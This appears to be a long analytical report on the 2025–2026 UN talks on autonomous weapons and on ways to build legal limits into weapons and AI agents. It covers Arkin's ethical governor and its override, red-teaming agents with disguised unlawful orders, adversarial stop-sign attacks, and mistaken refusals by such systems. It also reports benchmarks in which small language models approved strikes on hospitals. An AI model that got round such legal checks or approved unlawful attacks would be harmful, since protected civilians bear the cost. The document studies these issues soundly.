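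The landmine rules in Amended Protocol II limit how long a mine may take to destroy itself and what share may fail to do so. The December measure would require a shutdown mechanism but set no limits on its speed or reliability, so a munition that took a week to shut itself down, and did so in only a third of cases, might arguably comply.

### What the text lost

The restriction to military objectives by nature was among the limits removed from the text. The ICRC traces it to earlier versions of the rolling text, including that of May 2025. In the December draft it became a measure confining weapons to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", a looser phrase that humanitarian law does not define. A government could read that phrase as covering a school where a mortar team was sheltering, although the ICRC treats the restriction as unchanged. By July 2026 the chair's draft no longer contained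 the restriction. The ICRC proposed a sentence to restore it, but states adopted the report without it.

The ICRC's other main proposal, the ban on targeting people, was in neither the December draft nor the July one. Human Rights Watch asked for it too, but told delegates in September that it could wait for treaty negotiations. Both organisations urged states to accept the draft as a starting point.

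The December draft had also provided that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. It allowed them to keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures, which some observers regarded as a loophole. The chair removed the paragraph on 3 September. He explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken duties that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Armenia wanted the text to address the risks of transferring weapons with autonomous functions.

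Switzerland called the revised draft the minimum it could accept as a basis for further work, and warned that more deletions could jeopardize the whole package. After further deletions, the adopted report lacks references to ethics, the design and development of the weapons, predictability and explainability, and wider international law, as described in Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States pressed for changes. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

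Dropping the predictability requirement weakens the first of the ICRC's two bans. The July draft had required the functions that identify, select and engage targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, which the ICRC considered essential to real human control. Some delegations objected that humanitarian law contained no agreed terms of this kind. According to the chair's later summary, the adopted text requires that people *can* understand how the weapons will be used and what effects to expect. An army could meet that requirement by providing a good manual, even if its crews never read it.

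Dropping design and development is important for a similar reason. In December, states had provisionally agreed that designers must take the bans and control measures into account. Without that duty, a manufacturer could build a munition with no built-in limit on its flight time and leave each army to instruct its crews to observe a limit.

The December draft called for "human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch had asked states to put "human" before each noun, but the chair later described the adopted requirement as "control and human judgment". A government could argue from that wording that software may exercise some of the control, as long as a person exercised judgement earlier.

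| Provision | December 2025 draft | September 2026 | If it became binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's choice of target parameters | Weapon is still autonomous | Weapon is still autonomous unless people chose specific targets or a specific group | Fixed, with a disputed boundary |
| Target types, duration, area, number of engagements | States should limit them | Chair's revision followed the 2023 report; no maximum values | Adjustable within bounds each state sets |
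| Changes to mission parameters by the machine | No significant change without a person | "Material" becomes the standard term | Fixed for the machine, left open for commanders |
| Deactivation | Timely deactivation, self-destruction or similar | Kept in the July draft, which set no time limit | Mechanism fixed, speed and reliability left open |
| Only military objectives by nature | Restriction to "military objects" | Dropped | Left open |
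| Manufacture and transfer of unlawful weapons | States shall refrain | Dropped | Left open |
| Ban on targeting people | Absent | Absent | Left open |

The text also restates existing legal bans that no commander can adjust, such as those on attacking civilians and on using inherently indiscriminate weapons. The December draft had gone slightly further by prohibiting the use of an autonomous weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. The ICRC valued this rule because it turned a general principle into a test for a particular type of weapon, but whether a weapon passed would still depend on where and for how long a commander meant to use it.

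### The November mandate

In its report to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, the group recommended that the conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how work should continue. Stop Killer Robots, the ICRC and more than 70 states wanted the conference to open treaty negotiations. Austria warned that another mandate only to deliberate would not resolve the issues the group had left unsettled in its last week. Russia asked for a new mandate under which the group would remain "a forum for discussions". China and the United Kingdom each called for a mandate that could win broad agreement.

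On 21 November 2026 the conference extended the talks by two years. The new mandate keeps the consensus rule and leaves open whether the outcome will be legally binding. Opposition from the United States and Russia kept the conference from agreeing on a treaty mandate, an outcome reported in JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The result is closer to Russia's request than to Austria's, but the group can still draft treaty language.

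States that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), as they did with the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive, and the United Kingdom describes the CCW as uniquely suited to the subject. Supporters of the CCW point out that the major military powers belong to it. A treaty without those powers could still change what its members do. Parties to the Ottawa Convention have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, but Russia, which never joined, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

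### Objections and replies

The main opponents of a treaty hold that existing humanitarian law is enough and that autonomy can reduce civilian harm. They could also argue that much of the September text repeats that law, so turning it into a treaty would achieve little. The ICRC partly agrees, and wants its two additions so that the text does more than restate existing rules. These additions would take the most choice away from commanders.

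Restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature would forbid some lawful attacks. Suppose a mortar team has moved into an empty warehouse with no civilians nearby. The warehouse is a military objective only through its use, so the restriction would bar an autonomous weapon from searching for it. But a soldier who had seen the mortar could send a guided munition to that building. Under the chair's reading of the definition, this would not be an attack by an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target.

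The restriction would hamper armies more in wars where fighters travel in ordinary vehicles. An army fighting a militia that moves in civilian pickup trucks could not send munitions to search for the trucks by type, even across an empty desert. It would need a person to find and select each one, which takes more drones and more crews. Supporters of the restriction would accept this because the same profile would match the trucks of farmers and traders, whose only protection would be the army's assurance that the desert was empty.

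The ban on targeting people would prevent a small army from using autonomous guns to defend a long front at night, even if it lacked the soldiers to watch every gun and enemy infantry were the only people in front of its positions. The army could use remotely controlled guns instead, with one operator confirming targets for several of them, unless the enemy jammed the links. This objection to the ban is therefore strongest for units that have lost their communications, but those units are also the least able to stop a gun from firing at someone who is trying to surrender.

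Governments also worry about revealing their technology. Türkiye, which opposes using the group's work as a step towards a binding instrument, insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Limits on outward behaviour would largely meet this concern, because inspectors could time how long a munition flies without its link, just as they can lay a batch of mines and count how many still work after 120 days. They could not test a target profile as easily, since they would need to know which objects it was meant to exclude.

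It is also uncertain whether a treaty would hold better than national policy when a war goes badly. A defence ministry can change its own directive within a day, whereas the CCW was designed to make withdrawal slow. Withdrawal takes effect only after a year, and a state that is at war when the year ends remains bound until the conflict is over.

The Ottawa Convention has a similar rule, under which withdrawal takes effect after six months' notice but not while the withdrawing state is at war. This has given only limited protection. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice in 2025 because they feared a Russian attack, and the rule did not stop them because they were still at peace. Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw, so in July 2025 it declared that it was suspending the convention instead. The convention does not provide for suspension, and several other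 members objected.

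## Building legal limits into the machine

Ukraine's government suspended the mine ban during a war, and a commander under pressure can ignore a directive or a rule of engagement. Some engineers and lawyers therefore want to build legal limits into the weapon itself. A munition built this way would not attack a hospital or a surrendering soldier, even if its user ordered it to.

Supporters argue that software could follow the law in situations where people often fail to. Soldiers who kill civilians commonly say they were defending themselves. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) point out in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that a robot does not need to defend itself, so its designers could program it to let itself be destroyed rather than endanger civilians.

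Speed is another reason to build legal limits into the weapon. Some ship guns detect a threat and respond within seconds. Nardacci, who founded a group that campaigns for machines to recognise surrender, argues in *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems* (2026) that a person may need longer than that to judge whether someone is out of the fight. A check inside the weapon may be the only one that works in time.

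### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known version with US Army funding in the late 2000s. He called it an ethical governor, after the device that keeps a steam engine within safe bounds. It sits between the software that chooses a robot's actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it works in six steps:

1. The control software proposes an attack, for example on a convoy.
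2. The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The identification of the target must reach a level of certainty that people set before the mission.
3. The governor compares the statements with a list of prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It looks for an obligation, meaning an instruction in the rules of engagement to attack this kind of target. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
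5. It takes the most effective weapon on board and searches for the release position that would do the least harm. If the harm would still be too great for the importance of the target, it tries a less powerful weapon, and it blocks the attack if none will do.
6. If the attack passes every check, the robot may fire. Otherwise the robot continues its mission, and the governor reports which constraint stopped the attack.

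The fourth step is stricter than ordinary practice, because rules of engagement usually permit attacks without requiring them. Arkin and his co-authors argue that a machine needs more than permission to attack. If nobody had listed trucks as targets, a truck full of enemy soldiers could drive past unharmed.

Arkin's team tested a prototype of the governor on a simulated drone. One scenario came from a 2006 news report that the American military had declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The simulated drone identified enemy fighters inside the permitted zone and proposed to attack. The governor blocked the attack because the fighters were in a cemetery, which it treated as a cultural landmark.

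In another scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a parked taxi. The governor rejected positions from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital or the flats. It found one from which the bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi, and it allowed the attack.

The outcome in the taxi example still depends heavily on values that people choose. The team rated the convoy's military importance at two out of five, and its table allowed low civilian harm at that level. At level five, the table allowed high civilian harm. A user could therefore loosen the governor by raising the rating to five, without changing any prohibition.

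The cemetery example shows a different problem, a programmed rule that was stricter than humanitarian law. The rule forbade attacks on anything close to a cultural landmark. The law protects the landmark, but armed fighters do not gain protection by standing beside it. The programmers had replaced a legal question about harm with a question about distance, which a computer can answer more easily.

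These scenarios are evidence that the logic works when the governor has correct information. The simulation supplied the hospital's location and used hypothetical weapon data. A drone in a real war would have to recognise the hospital or carry an up-to-date map. Whether machines can recognise surrender or judge proportionality is a separate dispute.

### Law, mission rules and overrides

Arkin's design stores law and mission rules separately. A long-term memory holds prohibitions that stay the same across missions, chiefly those from the laws of war. A short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, including the obligations to attack. Arkin and colleagues describe who may change or override these rules, and the table below also gives the requirement for editing the long-term memory.

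| Change | Who may make it | Explanation and record |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the permanent prohibitions | Two people with special permission | Operators must accept the change in writing |
| Write the obligations for a mission | The author of the rules of engagement and a second person who translates them for the machine | The operator reads each obligation and ticks a box to accept it |
| Lift a prohibition during a mission | Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior | The operator ticks off each rule the attack would breach, and the system notifies higher authorities |
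| Stop an attack | The operator alone | None needed beforehand |

If the two people override the laws of war, the system also sends a record to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues expected that an operator who knew this would think harder before firing.

During a mission, then, the same two people can lift either a legal ban or a prohibition that came only from the rules of engagement. That is hard to reconcile with humanitarian law. Two officers may have the authority to widen a search zone, but they cannot authorise an attack on prisoners, however many other officers agree. Arkin and colleagues took their exception from the philosopher Michael Walzer, who thought that a leader facing an imminent catastrophe might have to break the rules and bear the guilt. Humanitarian law has no such general exception.

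A better reason to want an override is that the governor may be working from wrong information. Its map might still show a hospital that closed last year. But the same override would also let two officers bomb a working hospital. Arkin and colleagues generally advised against using the override and thought it might be wise to leave it out entirely, in which case the machine could make mistakes only by not firing.

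The override also needs careful engineering because, in the published logic, it reverses the governor's output. Suppose an operator uses it to stop an attack, and a moment later the governor detects an ambulance and changes its output from "fire" to "hold". If the override is still active, it reverses "hold" to "fire". A separate stop command that always takes priority would avoid this.

Arkin and colleagues also built a program that explains the rules to operators before a mission. In a feasibility experiment, one experimenter played a new user and tried two missions based on real events. One was the funeral, and the other came from a video in which a helicopter crew shot three insurgents and was then told to kill the one who was only wounded. The program displayed the relevant rules both times. The experiment did not measure whether real operators would act differently after reading them.

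### Minimally-just weapons

Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think the ethical governor is too ambitious a design, because software that reasons about proportionality and rules of engagement is likely to introduce fatal errors of its own. They propose "minimally-just" weapons, which would recognise only a short list of things to avoid. The list includes protected symbols such as the red cross, protected locations, and signs of surrender, including electronic beacons.

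People would still choose the target in the usual way, and the weapon need not be autonomous. Suppose a headquarters fires a guided missile at a warehouse, unaware that a clinic moved in last week. As the missile approaches, its camera detects a red cross on the roof. The missile abandons its target, follows a fail-safe instruction and records what happened. A week-old no-strike list would not have included the clinic.

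A missile in flight cannot hold fire, because it has to come down somewhere. The Golden Horde bombs had an empty test range to fall on, but a missile over a crowded city may have no safe place to land within reach, and diverting it could kill more people than letting it continue.

The weapon would react only to protected signs that its users did not expect. If planners already knew about a red cross at the target and had decided that the attack was lawful, the weapon would continue. The proposal therefore protects against mistakes, but only weakly against deliberate crimes. A commander who wanted to bomb a hospital could list its red cross as expected, and the missile would still strike. Arkin's governor would at least require a second person's approval.

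Galliott and Scholz report no trials of their own weapon design. They cite research on road signs as evidence that software can recognise a symbol when someone tries to disguise it. One group of researchers altered stop signs with marks that looked like ordinary wear. Software that labels pictures already cropped to the sign mistook the altered signs for 45-mph speed-limit signs every time. Another group then tested detectors, which must first find the sign in a wider scene, and these identified the altered signs correctly every time.

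Galliott and Scholz reasonably conclude that the first result exaggerated the danger, but the second is weak evidence for relying on these detectors in a weapon. The second paper's title says only that such signs do not "(currently)" fool detectors. A missile's sensors may have only a few seconds to detect a dusty red cross seen at an angle, and an enemy has a strong reason to keep looking for a disguise that works.

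Galliott and Scholz want states to share code and images openly to improve the software. This would lower the cost for poorer armies and let many people, including the enemy, look for weaknesses. They also suggest that the Red Cross could recommend this kind of recognition as a standard for legal reviews of weapons. Nardacci accepts that the law requires no particular design, but thinks that deliberately leaving out surrender recognition when it is achievable may deserve legal scrutiny. His argument will become stronger if the technology becomes cheap and reliable, because attackers must take feasible precautions.

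### The digital emblem

Recognition software needs something its sensors can detect. A camera can detect a red cross painted on a roof in daylight, but a munition that homes on radar signals cannot. In *A next generation protective emblem*, Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues argue that the emblem's visibility has not kept pace with autonomous weapons, and explore markings that work across several frequencies. Some medical ships and aircraft already use special light and radio signals under Additional Protocol I.

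The Red Cross is developing a "digital emblem" specifically for cyber operations. It would mark the computer systems of hospitals and humanitarian organisations so that military hackers could see that the law protects them. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026) sets out draft requirements for the Internet Engineering Task Force, the internet's main technical standards body. Before disrupting a server, a force would look up its domain name and check whether a valid emblem was attached.

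Armed forces will look for the emblem only if they trust it and can check it safely. Under the requirements, an enemy must therefore not be able to forge it, and nobody should be able to detect the check. If a hospital could see who was looking, an enemy could set up an emblem in the same way to get warning of an attack. No central body would control the emblems, and a hospital could remove its own if it feared that the emblem would attract attackers.

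When checks for an emblem cannot be detected, wrongdoing is harder to prove afterwards. A hospital might show that its emblem was available at the time of an attack, but only the attacker's records could show that the attacker had looked it up.

A munition searching for a target on the ground could not use this system, because a hospital tent has no domain name to look up. The draft allows for later versions that mark physical objects, for instance with an attached chip.

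Even the cyber version is not ready for use. The project's second phase launched globally on 9 July 2026, the date the ICRC (2026) had scheduled. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reported that only a prototype existed, which ETH Zurich had helped to develop. Its developers still have to test it and agree on standards for it. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, has scheduled a technical report, *Digital International Humanitarian Law Emblems*, for January 2028.

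*IHL's lighthouse navigating towards a digital emblem* (D'Cunha and Vignati, 2026) explains that the Red Cross intends to work with states to bring a digital emblem into humanitarian law once the standards are final. One possible route is to amend an existing treaty.

If engineers later extend the emblem to vehicles and buildings, forgery could become much harder. Someone entitled to use the emblem could still misuse it. A digital signature can prove that a government authorised the emblem on an ambulance, but not that the ambulance is carrying patients instead of ammunition.

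### Law-following AI

Recognising emblems would enforce only a few rules. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies design AI agents to obey the law in general. It defines agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. An earlier essay, *Law-Following AI 1*, describes a system that obeys a defined set of laws as if it were a human bound by them, whether or not the person it works for wants it to.

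In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before a government entrusts AI agents with its powers, someone should verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to. This matters in armed forces, which rely partly on soldiers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders. If obedient software replaces the analyst, the planner and the technician who prepare a strike, an unlawful order will pass through fewer people who might refuse it.

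The proposal concerns work done at a computer, so it suits headquarters software better than the software in a small munition. In the valley example, an agent preparing the mission file should refuse to load a target profile that matched ambulances. It might also detect a danger that a technician would miss. If headquarters extended the flight from 40 minutes to two hours, the agent could compare the new end time with reports of when farmers go into the fields and request a new casualty estimate.

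The difficulty is that someone has to define the "defined set" of laws. The ICRC and the American law of war manual differ, for example, on when soldiers may attack a farmer who lays bombs at night. An agent following one interpretation would refuse an order that an agent following the other would carry out. If each government chose the interpretation for its own agents, they would hold it only to its own view of the law. They would still be useful against a rogue commander, or against any order that is illegal under every interpretation.

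It is also uncertain whether developers can make an agent obey the law reliably. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) separates this technical question from the legal question of whether agents can have duties without becoming legal persons. An army would need to have skilled users try to get unlawful orders past the agent, for example by describing a hospital as a barracks, because an agent that refused only when the order openly mentioned a hospital would offer little protection.

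### Misused signs and lost protection

An enemy who knows what a weapon will not attack can exploit those limits. Troops might paint red crosses on ammunition trucks, or infantry might advance with their hands raised and open fire at close range. Both acts are unlawful. The infantry commit perfidy, which means inviting an enemy's trust in a legal protection in order to betray it. Galliott and Scholz also describe hiding behind a false red cross as perfidy, but Additional Protocol I bans killing, injuring or capturing people by perfidy, and a separate rule forbids misusing the emblem merely to avoid attack.

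Galliott and Scholz reply that a false emblem is conspicuous. A force that sees a red cross on a suspicious building can ask the Red Cross whether it knows of the site. If the emblem is false and the building is a military objective, planners can program the next weapon to account for the false emblem. This could work for a building that stays in place for several days, but it would not help much with a truck that a munition encounters 15 seconds before impact.

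Widespread misuse of the emblem would also put pressure on the attacker to switch off the weapon's ability to recognize it, which would most endanger the crews and patients of real ambulances. Human soldiers face the same temptation to stop trusting the emblem, so this is not a reason to prefer weapons that cannot detect it.

Fixed limits are harder to set for people and places that can lose their legal protection. A weapon programmed never to fire at hospitals could not strike enemy observers directing artillery from a hospital roof, even where the law allowed the attack. The attacker could send soldiers or use a different weapon, but that might take longer or lead to more deaths.

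Designers could let an authorised person tell the weapon that a hospital has lost its legal protection. That person could lie, but a weapon with no way to receive this information will sometimes be wrong even if its sensors are perfect, because the facts can change what the law allows at hospitals and schools. Whether to allow an override is easier to decide for absolute bans, such as the ban on attacking a soldier who is surrendering. Nobody can lawfully order that attack, so an override would be legitimate only to correct a mistake about whether he is surrendering.

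### Mistaken refusals

A weapon can also hold fire by mistake when nobody is cheating. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, warned that Arkin's governor could become a "choke" that prevents many legitimate attacks and makes the weapon useless to an army. Programmers cannot foresee every situation, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) identifies this as a weakness of rule-based systems generally.

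Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes, and in five of them the staff have overlooked a clinic. Suppose also that its recognition software spots 95 per cent of real emblems and wrongly sees one in 2 per cent of the other strikes. The software would probably save four or five clinics and abort about 20 lawful attacks. Roughly four out of five refusals would be mistakes, so commanders might come to see it as a nuisance, even though it had saved nearly all the clinics.

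Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the 20 aborted attacks would have achieved. If the targets were parked trucks, the army could usually try again the next day, but if one was a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, aborting that attack could lead to more civilian deaths than an attack on a clinic would have caused.

Defenders reply that wrongly firing is legally worse than wrongly holding fire. Humanitarian law forbids many attacks but hardly ever requires one, so a weapon that wrongly holds fire will rarely break the law, while one that wrongly fires may kill people the law protects. For this reason, Arkin prefers a machine that errs only by not firing.

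The reply is legally sound, but a commander is also responsible for the lives of soldiers and civilians on the defended side. If a weapon's built-in limits stop it from firing at an incoming missile, that may be lawful, but the missile could still kill a ship's crew.

The case for a built-in refusal therefore varies with the weapon. A gun that fires only at small, very fast objects skimming the sea is unlikely to encounter a red cross, and if it mistakenly refuses to fire, the ship could sink. A loitering munition searching for trucks near a town is much more likely to encounter an ambulance, and if it mistakenly refuses to attack a truck, its crew can often send another munition.

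## Whether legal judgements can be made in advance

People set an autonomous munition's limits before an attack. For example, it may be programmed not to strike anything marked with a red cross, and its commander may limit its search to 40 minutes. Some lawyers argue that setting limits in advance cannot fulfil a commander's legal duty, because the law requires a person to judge each attack as it happens. If they are right, better limits would not make autonomous weapons lawful, no matter who set them.

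### Tying a commander's hands

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, base their argument on administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. A licensing officer, for example, must consider each application on its merits and may not decide in advance to reject them all. English lawyers call that mistake fettering a discretion. Lieblich and Benvenisti think armies have a similar duty towards the people they might kill. In their view, modern war is less a contest between equal states than an exercise of government power over individuals, often in places where no other authority can protect them.

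In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Obligation to Exercise Discretion*, a talk to the Geneva experts, Lieblich (2016) tied this duty to a rule in Additional Protocol I that armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians. He read the rule as requiring commanders and soldiers to keep exercising discretion until the last moment before they fire. With an autonomous weapon, nobody exercises discretion at that moment, because its programming has already determined how it will respond.

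Lieblich gave two reasons for the duty. The first is respect for the person in danger, who should not die because of a calculation in which nobody considered him. The second is that nobody can foresee everything that will happen in a war, so decisions that nobody can adjust will turn out badly in the long run, even if some turn out well. He also pointed to a European data protection rule that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by automated processing. He argued that a state that protects its own citizens from automated decisions about their affairs can hardly let a computer decide whether foreigners live.

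*Programmed to Obey* (2025) adds an argument that would hold even if machines followed the rules better than people do. Humanitarian law permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not oblige anyone to carry them out. A sniper who sees an enemy soldier washing his socks in a stream may lawfully shoot him or spare him. A weapon programmed to attack everything that matches its target profile would kill him. A government could write some acts of mercy into its rules of engagement, but it could not list every situation that might call for mercy.

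Lieblich accepted that people exercise discretion over an autonomous weapon in advance, but objected that the programmer does so before there is any case to consider. He thought the commander who launches the weapon also faced a problem. If she cannot predict what it will do, she has not really decided, but if she can predict it exactly, the weapon is too simple to apply humanitarian law. If she can adjust it up to the last minute, it may not be autonomous. He also did not think designers could solve the problem by making the weapon stop in complicated situations, since recognising that a situation is complicated already takes judgement.

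Administrative law is less strict than the argument suggests. Lieblich supported the ban on fettering discretion with *British Oxygen*, a case in which a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld the policy because officials may follow a general rule if they stay willing to listen to someone with something new to say. By analogy, a commander could set limits in advance as long as someone could still learn new facts and stop the attack. That would allow a munition with a working data link and an attentive crew, but not one whose link the enemy has jammed.

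The argument also fits some wars better than others. Lieblich expected advanced armies to use autonomous weapons mainly against armed groups in failing states, where the comparison with government is plausible. It is harder to see a Ukrainian brigade as governing the Russian brigade opposite. He replied that even enemy soldiers are owed some discretion, because someone has to notice when one of them is out of the fight. He also limited his conclusion to machines that cannot reflect on their own reasoning.

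### Why legal rules are hard to program

Even if the law lets a commander decide in advance, the machine still has to carry out the decision. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2022) describes three obstacles to this, arguing against Arkin's claim that robots might follow the laws of war more reliably than soldiers.

One obstacle is the variety of rules. In chess, one rule requires white to move first, and another permits a player to castle when the pieces are in certain positions. The laws of war also mix requirements, permissions and bans. Some are so specific that anyone who understands them knows how to apply them, while others are very general. People grasp these differences without thinking, but a programmer has to make each one explicit.

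Vague language is another obstacle to making legal judgements in advance. Additional Protocol I requires "all reasonable precautions" in attacks at sea or in the air. This rule can restrict a pilot severely or hardly at all, depending on what the people applying it are used to treating as reasonable.

The last obstacle is that people have to read rules together. The Hague Regulations of 1907 forbid killing enemies "treacherously". The US Army's 1956 manual interpreted this as a ban on assassination, which few readers would guess from the text alone. Schieman also describes counter-insurgency campaigns in which rules of engagement let soldiers attack unmarked vehicles that seemed to be helping the wounded, because fighters used such vehicles to recover weapons. A soldier applying that rule has to reconcile it with the purpose of protecting medical care.

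The same difficulty appears in *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), which lists ten ranked rules of engagement for a language model that helps to run a military checkpoint. The highest-ranked rules forbid lethal force unless sensors confirm hostile intent. A lower-ranked rule limits the system to observing and reporting if it suspects that civilians are present. Civilians are nearly always present at a checkpoint, so a system that followed this rule literally could not respond to a gunman in the queue. The higher-ranked rules would not override it, because they forbid force without confirmation but do not authorise force once hostile intent is confirmed. A human guard would probably see that the drafters had not meant this.

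Schieman has some sympathy with the objection that an army needs weapons whose attacks are lawful, whether or not the weapons understand the law. But he worries that a machine trained on examples of lawful attacks may learn to spare civilians only in situations like those examples. An observer could not tell this apart from a rule against ever targeting civilians until an unusual case came up, and wars produce many. He does not think any of the three obstacles is impossible to overcome. Vague language is already less of an obstacle, since language models now answer most written questions about the laws of war correctly.

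### Judging the attack as a whole

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply to Lieblich that the person who launches one judges the whole attack by deciding where it may happen, how long it may last and what it may hit. Suppose a navy sends a munition to search an empty stretch of sea for enemy warships. The captain does not need to know which ship it will strike if every ship that matches the target profile is a lawful target. This also resolves part of the commander's dilemma, because a simple, predictable weapon that cannot apply all of humanitarian law does not need to if the commander uses it where the hard legal questions do not arise.

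Armed forces have long relied on judgements made in advance. A cruise missile may fly for an hour after launch, and a mine may stay in place for months before it explodes. The missile is less like an autonomous weapon, because someone has already chosen and checked the building it will hit, though the people nearby may change during the flight. A mine is a closer comparison, since nobody has chosen its victim. But states have put special limits on mines, and most have banned anti-personnel mines. The law can therefore accept judgements made long beforehand, but for mines, states thought ordinary judgement by commanders was not enough.

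Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that the person who launches such a weapon cannot verify a target by its category alone, because the duty to verify concerns the particular person or object that will be hit. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object in front of a sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari cites the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general, in which the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges refused to treat attacks as lawful on the basis of the character of the zones where they took place, and required a case-by-case decision.

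Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirming that the object about to be struck is the one that was checked. The attacker cannot do the last task until the weapon has found something, and so cannot complete verification at launch. Nor can the attacker judge proportionality then, because weighing a target's value against the harm to civilians nearby requires knowing which target it is.

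This is a problem for the ICRC as well as for armies. Sari reads the ICRC as requiring people to finish verifying targets before they activate the weapon. If he is right that they cannot, either a person must supervise the weapon after launch or the machine must complete the verification. That would not make every such weapon unlawful, because the duty is to do what is feasible, not to guarantee the result. But the weapon's settings alone would never complete the necessary legal judgements.

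How much is left for the machine to do varies widely. Before launching a Harpy, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, load a library of their signals and set how close a match must be. The munition then detects a signal, compares it with the library and dives if they match, or aborts if the radar switches off. Sari considers the machine's share modest because the signal it matches is the feature that defines the category of target, and because it strikes at once, before its information can go out of date.

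His other example is the SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael that compares camera images with types of target it has learned. Normally the pilot assigns a target to each bomb. Rafael has said that it might add automatic selection of a second target, and that users' own policy and rules of engagement would determine whether a bomb may attack something else if it cannot find the assigned target. Changing one setting could therefore allow the bomb to select a target that no person had chosen.

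Sari then imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for both air-defence launchers and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds, and tracks its chosen target until impact. People would still have decided which categories of target were lawful, but the machine would classify vehicles by appearance and choose between them. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Additional Protocol I requires the attacker to choose the one where an attack is likely to endanger civilians least. A ranking based only on military value would not account for that danger.

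How long an advance judgement stays valid is unsettled. As Sari notes, Boulanin and colleagues listed this in 2021 among the questions states still had to answer. Probably no single number of hours would suit every case, because a judgement about warships in mid-ocean may hold all day, while one about the ammunition truck that became an ambulance would have been wrong within the hour.

### Testing language models on the law

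Several recent studies have tested how well large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots, do the legal work that might be left to machines. The results apply more to planning software at a headquarters than to munitions, most of which could not process a written rule of engagement. Each test also supplies the facts as text, so the model does not have to determine from a blurred image whether a building is a school.

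*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American texts on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. Language models drafted the questions and people checked them. The models' average scores ranged from 81.1 to 95.4 per cent, while guessing would have scored about 33 per cent. The models did well on stated facts and clear rules, and worse when they had to weigh competing values or resolve ambiguity.

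One test question describes a strike that will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions, so a model can give it without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive. The test therefore measures knowledge of the rules more than skill in applying them, and Johns and colleagues warn against treating a high score as evidence that a model is ready for autonomous use.

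Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *WARBENCH*. They adapted 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to draft a plan of action as the commander. Three language models marked the plans against checklists that experts in military law helped design. The compliance score is the share of the scenarios' legal constraints that a model's plans respected.

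| Model tested | Where it ran | Compliance score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Company's servers | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Company's servers | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Company's servers | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | Company's servers | 75.6–82.2% |
| Three small models | A laptop | 31.0–38.5% |

The small models matter most for a weapon that has lost its data link, because it can use only its onboard computer. These models' output often approved strikes on hospitals with no mention that hospitals are protected. When Li and colleagues compressed the models to save memory, one model's score fell from 31.0 to 7.5 per cent. Even compressed models finished within five seconds in fewer than 15 per cent of scenarios.

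Most violations happened because a model failed to identify a legal constraint that applied, which is easier to fix than deliberate disregard for the law. Asking models to reason before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points, and Li and colleagues suggest having them list the main legal constraints first. Conflicting information was a more serious problem. When the team replaced 40 per cent of the tactical details with contradictory reports, Claude Opus 4.6's tactical quality score fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Models tended to rely on one report and disregard the other instead of responding more cautiously.

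These scores date from January and February 2026, and newer models would probably do better. The marking is open to question because three of the nine models also served as judges, but Li and colleagues checked the method on 27 scenarios and found that the judges usually agreed with human experts.

A model may also refuse an unlawful order and still propose an unlawful attack. Hernandez Delgado describes a 2025 experiment in which Mavi and colleagues gave eight models 322 openly unlawful requests, including some for advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of them, and GPT-4o refused over 98 per cent.

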